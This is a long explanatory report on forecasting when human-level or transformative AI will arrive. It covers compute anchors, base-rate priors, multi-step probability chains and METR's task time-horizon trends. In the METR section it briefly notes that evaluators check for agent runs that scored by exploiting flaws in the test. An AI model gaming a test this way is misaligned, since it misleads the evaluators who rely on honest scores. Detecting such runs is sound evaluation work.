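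Two years after the report, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised its probability by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The main reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. Cotra now thought that AI that automated most AI research would soon lead to everything else, and that training it might not require long horizons. Cotra had also underestimated the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and now expected rising investment to speed up research. Cotra did not cite a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress, although a reader commented that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

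### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Spending and the price of computation had changed roughly as predicted. The largest error was Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, when the measured rate was about 200 percent, a threefold gain each year. Over ten years, the difference compounds to 3.6 orders of magnitude.

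According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so a requirement of 10^35 is 10^12 times as much. Growing by that factor takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was even later than the slower rate implies because the forecast assumed growth would slow after 2025.

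Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress started from the 70 percent annual efficiency gain in OpenAI's AlexNet study, then almost the only measurement available. Cotra reduced that rate because researchers had worked directly on the study's image test, while nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that did not exist. The reduction accounts for about a third of the estimate's error, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest came from the choice of task, because matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and efficiency improves faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the component that had received the least research.

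Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research had pointed out before the post-mortem that Cotra used a probability distribution for the computation required but single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecast therefore looked more certain than it was, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

The post-mortem tests the growth rates against data, but it can compare the final date only with other people's current forecasts, so it does not settle how much compute human-level AI needs. The 200 percent figure is also uncertain, and Gundlach's lower estimate of 1.6 times a year would make Cotra's assumption look much less wrong.

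So far, compute has grown enough to test only the lowest anchor, the lifetime one. The largest models have now used roughly 10^30 effective operations, measured with 2020 algorithms. That is a hundred times the lifetime median, and the models are not yet transformative in Cotra's sense. If effective compute keeps growing twelvefold a year, it reaches the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031, the long-horizon median in 2033 and the evolution median in 2037. If growth slows to 2.8-fold after 2028, as in the earlier example, the last three dates become 2034, 2039 and 2048.

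### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach estimates the computation needed from how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's, without using comparisons to the brain. The reasoning is that if a model could write whole research papers that an expert could not distinguish from those of competent scientists, it could do much of the intellectual work that goes into them.

Consider a judge who reads a text one token at a time. At each token an ideal judge compares how probable it was for a human author with how probable it was for the model, and multiplies these ratios together. The evidence builds up at a rate equal to the model's excess error, the gap between its error in predicting human text and the lowest error any predictor could achieve. Some error always remains because human writing is partly unpredictable. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about

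number of tokens = ln(9) / excess error per token

to become 90 percent sure. Scaling laws link this excess error to training compute, so a forecaster can work backwards from a length of text to a number of operations.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law gives an excess error of about 0.24 for a training run of 6 × 10^23 operations. The ideal judge would recognise such a model as a machine after nine tokens. The excess error falls roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, so passing for human over a text ten times longer takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

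Real judges are much less perceptive than the ideal judge, and the method includes a factor for this. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, the same law implies a requirement of about 10^37 operations if human experts need ten times as much text as the ideal judge, and about 10^31 if they need a hundred times as much. Patel's Skeptic gave a figure between these two, 10^35, for a model able to write a scientific paper. A guess about human perceptiveness can therefore change the estimate as much as the choice between Cotra's short and long horizons.

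Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, because a model can be useful long before its text is indistinguishable from a person's, and reinforcement learning may teach a skill with less computation than imitation does. But the bound depends on the scaling law holding many orders of magnitude beyond the data behind it. Another weakness is that finished papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discarded ideas that led to them.

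### Davidson's model of gradual automation

Cotra and the Direct Approach estimate when one sufficiently large training run becomes affordable. Tom Davidson, who had earlier made a forecast from base rates alone, added a model of what happens before then. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that organisations could profitably put it to use within about a year.

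Davidson's model divides work into tasks and assumes that AI can automate more of them as effective compute grows. In his central estimate, going from 1 percent of tasks to 20 percent takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20 percent to all of them takes a further 10,000-fold increase. Partial automation speeds up progress because AI does some of the research on chips and algorithms, and its usefulness attracts investment. The AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model, simulates a similar feedback loop.

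The preset inputs on Davidson's interactive website set the computation requirement at 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms, and that single run reached full automation of the economy around 2040. Alexander gives Davidson's median for AGI as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gives without the feedback.

John Crox (2025), in *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, updated two parts of the preset. Effective compute had been growing about twelvefold a year, rather than the 2.5-fold the preset assumed, and correcting this alone moved full automation to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement. AI systems of late 2024 embodied about 10^27 effective operations and, in Crox's judgment, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. On Davidson's scale, that left a little over five orders of magnitude to full automation, so Crox set the requirement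 at 2 × 10^32. Lowering the requirement alone moved full automation to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

The first correction is based on measured trends, but the second depends heavily on the 2.5 percent figure, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. On one set of research engineering tasks, the best models had matched people who worked for about four hours. Converting that result into a share of all AI research is guesswork, and Crox accepts that the figure could have been 0.25 or 15 percent. The gap between 1 percent and full automation is just as uncertain, and could be twelve orders of magnitude instead of six. Less than a month remains for the scenario in which AI automates every task by the end of 2026.

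### A worked example

A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations required follows a normal distribution centred on 34.5, the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, with a standard deviation of 3. The requirement then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 10^31.5 and 10^37.5 operations, assuming 2020 algorithms.

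The supply estimate starts from Crox's figure of 10^27 at the end of 2024. Two years of growth at twelvefold a year bring it to about 1.4 × 10^29. Crox counts with 2022 algorithms, so threefold algorithmic progress a year requires multiplying by nine, which gives roughly 10^30 at the end of 2026. From there, one forecast continues twelvefold growth, and the other slows to 2.8-fold a year after 2028.

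The normal curve puts 6.7 percent of its probability below 10^30. Developers have already used that much without reaching human-level AI, so the forecaster removes this part and rescales the rest:

P(by year t) = [Φ(z_t) − Φ(z_0)] / [1 − Φ(z_0)], where z = (log10 of supply − 34.5) / 3

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and z_0 is the value of z for today's supply. If growth stays constant, supply reaches 10^34.3 operations by the end of 2030. Then z_t is −0.07 and z_0 is −1.5, so the probability is (0.473 − 0.067) / 0.933, or 44 percent.

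This still assumes that some amount of compute is enough for human-level AI. Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would achieve it with a large but not astronomical amount of compute, so the last column shows each probability multiplied by 0.8.

| Supply forecast | By the end of | Effective compute | If some feasible amount suffices | With a 20% chance that none does |
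|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 2030 | 10^34.3 | 44% | 35% |
| Constant growth | 2040 | 10^45.1 | over 99% | 80% |
| Slowdown after 2028 | 2030 | 10^33.1 | 27% | 22% |
| Slowdown after 2028 | 2040 | 10^37.5 | 83% | 66% |

If compute keeps growing at a constant rate, the forecast for 2040 depends almost entirely on the 20 percent chance that no amount of compute is enough, because supply overtakes nearly every requirement in the distribution. Limits on chips and money make fourteen more years of such growth unlikely, however, and after a slowdown the forecast depends much more on the size of the requirement. Raising the centre of the distribution by three orders of magnitude, to 10^37.5, leaves the constant-growth forecast at 80 percent but cuts the slowdown forecast from 66 percent to 40 percent.

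The 20 percent probability that no feasible amount of computation is enough should also rise with each year that supply grows without producing human-level AI, because each such year rules out some of the lower requirements. If growth slowed after 2028 and human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2040, that probability would have risen to about 60 percent.

The published models differ in how much probability they give this possibility. Cotra reserved 10 percent for requirements above all the anchors, and the limits on spending and chip prices put some of the higher anchors out of reach. Together these account for the 22 percent chance that the compute would still be unaffordable in 2100. Davidson's preset has a single finite requirement, so a run of the model can predict a late arrival but includes no chance that compute is the wrong ingredient. The Direct Approach also leaves out that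 chance as long as its scaling law holds, because the excess error eventually becomes small enough for a text of any length.

A reader's review of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* suggests that sceptics can still use the framework. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can shift probability towards very high compute requirements and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This works arithmetically, but the model then contributes little, since the sceptic has to supply the answer to the main question.

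### What brains can reveal about algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about AI risk, rejected biological anchors altogether in 2021. He argued that the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, so the brain's use of computation is weak evidence about an algorithm that nobody has invented. A brain comparison made in 1980 would have given the same number of operations as one made in 2020, although the AI methods of 1980 could not have made use of that much computation. Cotra added one order of magnitude to account for the inefficiency of 2020 networks, but the size of this correction was a judgment. Yudkowsky also expected a paradigm change that a smooth rate of algorithmic progress would not capture, and so he thought human-level AI would arrive before 2050.

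*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) develops the objection by arguing that rough estimates work when each factor is slightly wrong, because random errors partly cancel. If five factors are each off by about a factor of two in random directions, the product is usually off by less than a factor of five. This cancellation does not protect a forecaster who does not understand the quantity being estimated. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, where nematodes account for more than 90 percent of the computation, although the processing inside individual worms had no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved.

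Alexander answers that the extreme anchors hardly affected the result because they roughly cancel out. A forecaster who keeps only the medium-horizon anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gets almost the same dates. The essay objects that a method producing absurd estimates at both ends gives no reason to trust the ones in the middle. That seems right as a criticism of the weights, but the medium-horizon anchor has its own justification, which doesn't depend on the argument about worms.

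In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms of the method but still finds its estimates useful as limits. If developers could afford to repeat the whole computation of evolution, they would have at least one crude route to human-level intelligence, and better algorithms could only reduce the computation needed. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) likewise treats the model as only one input to a forecast.

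Even the upper limit is somewhat uncertain. Evolution needed an environment as well as animals' brains, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses the computation needed to simulate that environment. A reply there suggests that about 10 billion graphics cards, one for each human-sized creature, could render a detailed environment, and that cleverer simulation might reduce the computation by a further factor of a million. But if simulations improve more slowly than learning algorithms, the environment could account for the larger share of the computation.

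Events since 2020 have partly supported each side. As Cotra's approach assumed, larger training runs kept producing better models without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected. But forecasters now favour dates closer to Yudkowsky's, and some progress came from a source missing from Cotra's model. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Alexander considers this effect too small to explain the error in Cotra's model, and a commenter on the *Contra* essay notes that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people. Still, a requirement stated only in training compute omits part of what determines a model's ability.

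The faster effective compute grows, the less an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date. An error of three orders of magnitude shifts the date by less than three years while effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but by almost seven years at 2.8-fold growth.

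## Estimates from base rates and from chains of required steps

Before modelling gradual automation, Davidson made a forecast that used almost no information about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year, this person heard how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI (software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost). Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by a later date.

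### Counting years as failed attempts

Davidson treats each year of research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had proposed a rule for such cases: after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Before any attempts, the rule gives 50 percent. The researchers at Dartmouth would therefore have expected AGI within a year at even odds, and within ten years with a probability of 91 percent. Davidson replaced this starting value with a lower one:

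chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

The chance of success in the first year is 1/N, n is the number of failed years, and v sets how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the estimate starts at 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, it falls to 1/600 when v is 0.1 but only to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson found the first drop too large and the second too small, and mostly used a v of 1, which gives 1/150.

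The choice of N matters much more. Davidson settled on 1/300, which implies a 25 percent chance of success within a century. Eleven successful efforts in science and technology took a median of 75 years, but this list leaves out failed projects. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. Developments that transform work are so rare that Davidson put the chance for AGI below 1/130. Davidson considered all these comparisons weak and accepted anything from 1/1000 to 1/100.

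The 71 years from 1956 to 2026 passed without AGI, so the chance for 2027 is 1/371. The chance of another failure in every year to the end of 2040 is

370/371 × 371/372 × … × 383/384 = 370/384

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves 14/384, or about 4 percent, for AGI between 2027 and 2040. Starting from 1/100 gives 8 percent, and starting from 1/1000 gives 1 percent.

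Seven decades of failure to build AGI have only reduced Davidson's estimate of the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/371. His forecast is low mainly because he expected AGI to be difficult even before counting those failures. Anyone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2040 therefore needs a better reason than the failures so far.

### Counting researchers and computation

AI research now involves far more people and machines each year than it did in the 1960s. Davidson therefore also counted each 1 percent increase in the total years worked by AI researchers as an attempt. In a typical field, the equivalent total grows 4.3 percent a year, which gives about four attempts a year. Davidson estimated 11 percent growth for AI, which gives between ten and eleven. Each year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, which increases the number of both past failures and future attempts.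 The calculation for 2027 to 2040 becomes 35/(300 + 176 + 34), or about 7 percent.

Davidson also counted 1 percent increases in the compute of the largest training run. This gave the highest of Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
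| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column leaves out failures before about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Some of the calculations behind the 15 percent figure also leave out early years.

The compute estimate depends heavily on how much the largest training run grows. Davidson considered growth from GPT-3 to 2036 of 3.3 orders of magnitude in a conservative case and 6.3 in an aggressive one. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, training compute has already grown by more than four orders of magnitude since GPT-3.

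The starting estimate can be updated to 2040 using Davidson's assumption that one doubling of research effort is worth about five doublings of compute. It then implies a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time training compute has grown 27 orders of magnitude beyond what a dollar bought in 1956. Developers have covered about 22 of those orders of magnitude without reaching AGI. If compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards, it gains another 3.9 orders by the end of 2040, and the probability of AGI by then is 3.9/(27 + 22 + 3.9), or about 7 percent. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year throughout, the probability is 15 percent.

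For the overall forecast, Davidson averaged the three ways of counting and assigned a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was 8 percent by 2036 and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), about 11 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2100. Davidson also calculated that the 2036 probability would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

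A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could assign a probability to. Davidson argues that the trials only serve to spread probability over the total effort required. If forecasters fix the chance of success over, say, the first twenty years, the result hardly depends on whether each trial is a year or a month.

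A more serious weakness is that Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI already is. In 2021 this made the near-term probabilities too high, since AI was then far from AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low, because a forecast based only on the fact that AGI does not exist yet would be the same whether AI had stagnated or improved enormously.

### A chain of ten steps

A forecaster can instead list every step that has to happen and multiply their probabilities. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) does this. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

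| Required by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
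| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The chain includes a learning step because some jobs take people decades of practice to master, and an AI that learned at the same pace would miss the deadline. An AI can't speed up its practice by making many attempts at once if each attempt depends on the result of the last, as when a chef adjusts a recipe after every soufflé.

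The lowest probability, 16 percent, comes from comparing requirements with supply, as the compute models do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's processing speed at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They divided the possible requirements into ten equally likely levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. If computing became ten times cheaper, which they gave a 50 percent chance, only the lowest level would be affordable. Each further factor of ten would make one more level affordable:

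0.50 × 10% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40% = 15.6%

The definition is also very demanding. AI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. An AI that was as intelligent as a person and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it were too expensive to run widely, though it could still meet Patel's looser standard. Removing the steps for running costs, robots and mass production leaves 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.38, or about 9 percent, where 0.38 is the combined chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay. This is approximate, since training such an AI would still take a lot of computing. Still, the definition seems to explain most of the gap between 0.4 percent and ordinary forecasts of human-level AI.

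### Correlated steps and alternative routes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The odds are higher if the steps tend to succeed together. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance when considered alone. If the steps are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If they either all succeed or all fail, the chance is 80 percent. If each step after the first has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance is about 50 percent.

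The multiplication is therefore valid, provided the forecaster imagines a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did this. They assumed that chip factories and power stations would be built much faster than they would otherwise expect. Correlation can also lower a conditional probability, and they raised the risks of regulation and war because governments might react to a rival that was close to AGI.

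They don't seem to have done this completely. The running-cost step and the chip-production step both depend on how much computing an AI worker needs. In about 60 percent of the cases that pass the cost step, the worker needs at most 10^16 operations a second, the bottom of the range they use to estimate demand for chips. Yet they treat seven levels of demand as equally likely, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to more than a billion. Giving more weight to the lower levels would raise the 46 percent estimate.

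Critics also object that the chain leaves out ways that success at one step could make up for failure at another. AI that learns slowly could run as thousands of copies that pool their experience. AI that cannot do physical work might still automate research and then help design better robots. Leaving out such possibilities can make the estimate much too low. If success requires only that the total of five independent quantities be above average, the chance is about one half, but the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32.

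Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they kept the steps general enough to cover many routes, and that their only narrow assumption is that AI will run on silicon transistors. They considered pooled experience, but thought that much real work gives feedback too slowly. They also doubted that early AGI could greatly shorten the years it takes to build chip factories and power stations. These replies are strongest for physical work at global scale and weaker for human-level AI in cognitive work, which needs neither robots nor enough machines to do a tenth of the world's labour.

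### How the steps look in 2026

No event up to December 2026 has settled any of the ten steps, but several probabilities now look out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as a main example of how slowly AI masters ordinary jobs. Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). But in November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected unusual situations like this to be hard.

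The learning step has changed the most, because of reinforcement learning. The 40 percent estimate now looks too low for work that a computer can check, though jobs whose results take months to appear remain a problem.

Computing has also become cheaper faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They extrapolated a gain of about 27 percent a year in chip performance per dollar, but the actual rate since 2023 has been 49 percent. Over fifteen years, their rate would produce a 38-fold improvement and the recent rate a 400-fold one. Nobody yet knows how much computing a human-level AI worker needs. If it needs as much as they estimate the brain uses, the largest data centre of 2026 could run at most fifteen such workers. AI that writes software already runs on a tiny fraction of a site that size, so at least some skilled work requires far less computing.

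Data centres have passed 10 gigawatts of capacity, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 95 percent chance, and AI chip production has probably passed 200,000 wafers a year, which they gave 90 percent. Treating both as certain raises the probability of the combined step only from 46 to 48 percent, because most of the doubt is about much larger requirements. Robots are further behind. The 2023 estimate called for about 40 million a year, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success.

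The remaining steps stay unresolved until 2043, but more than three years have passed without a derailment. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay would have risen from 38 to 45 percent. The gain is smaller if the risk grows as AGI approaches, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect.

Moderate changes to several probabilities can greatly change their product. Suppose a forecaster now gives 80 percent to algorithms, 70 to learning, 40 to running costs, 60 to robots, 60 to chips and power, and 45 to avoiding delay. The result is 3.6 percent, nine times the original estimate. For human-level AI in cognitive work alone, the same forecaster would multiply only the probabilities for algorithms, learning and avoiding delay, and get 25 percent.

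## Extrapolating what AI systems can do

Davidson's base rates don't account for how capable AI already is, and the compute models rely on a guess about how computation translates into ability. A forecaster can instead measure ability directly, plot it against time and extend the line. The two most common measures are the length of the tasks an AI can complete and a combined score across many tests.

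### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as a command line, then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Staff look for runs in which the agent earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

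For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the success rates. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For a task of length t it can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b). That is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

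A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50 percent success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore fix only some of its failures.

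### How fast horizons have grown

METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. Growth since 2024 has been faster.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Rate reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

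The middle two figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post by ryan_greenblatt (2025). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024 and puts it at 40 percent, which would shorten the doubling time from seven months to five. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

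The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on one or two attempts, or on an estimate if nobody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. The check also could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

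A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each multiple of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may reflect this easy stretch. Above 30 minutes, each multiple of human time adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty, which better supports extrapolating from today's horizons.

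### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best models could solve most of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to estimate. Cotra, who now works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because once a model solves most of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few long ones that remain.

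Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. If three people each spend a month on one, METR pays for about 500 hours of skilled work to get a single data point. When METR (2026) expanded the collection in January, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks far longer than those in the original collection. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Opus 4.5 reached five hours in late 2025, so this is three doublings in roughly a year, which fits a doubling time of about four months.

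The update also tested judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than usefulness. The two verbal grades show improvement but can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

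### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is useful only while models get some questions right and others wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks, links easy old tests and hard new ones on a common scale. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then finds the values that best explain the observed scores:

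expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Two models scored on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were scored on both.

The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025. The estimate of the earlier pace is less reliable, because Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023. Epoch AI also looked for a single date when the pace changed, but notes that a real acceleration may be more gradual.

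The index and the time horizons agree fairly well. When horizons were doubling every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, the index rose by 8 points a year. When they were doubling every four months, or three times a year, it rose by 15 points a year. Each doubling corresponded to about five points in both periods. A straight line on the index and an exponential curve in hours can therefore describe the same progress, and some forecasters use index scores to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. METR has also used an internal Anthropic version of the index to look for faster research at the company, as Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

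The agreement between the two measures is only partly reassuring, because both depend heavily on programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. The scale also has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that none of the available measures has equal steps, as a thermometer does. The step from 150 to 160 could be much larger or smaller in practical terms than the step from 140 to 150. Nobody knows which score corresponds to human level, so forecasters must convert the index into something else to get a date.

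### From hours to a working year

Time horizons at least have a unit that people understand. Suppose a forecaster decides that an AI able to complete a task of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would count as human-level. Starting from an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log2(2,000 / 3.1) = 9.3

The doublings would be complete by mid-2029 if each took four months, or by late 2031 if each took seven. The AI would arrive after 2040 only if doublings averaged more than about 19 months, almost three times as long as in the slower of the two historical trends.

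Later estimates of the starting point are higher. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, inferred from index scores. The working week that Faisal reports is presumably a 50 percent horizon.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each | Longest average that still meets 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
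| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 | 19 months |
| 26.7 hours at 80%, September 2026 | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 | 28 months |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 5.6 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 | 30 months |

The two 80 percent figures differ by three doublings, though less than four months separate them. Models can hardly have improved that quickly, so most of the difference probably comes from the conversion. Even so, the choice of starting point moves the date by less than two years. Whether the trend continues matters much more.

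### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen to the trend if developers could no longer expand their computing as fast. They began with two equations. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and the algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

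dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute for experiments grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times its growth rate. Assuming that training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

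Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with compute roughly in a straight line over four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent. The researchers do not consider the test decisive, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and had only two families to compare.

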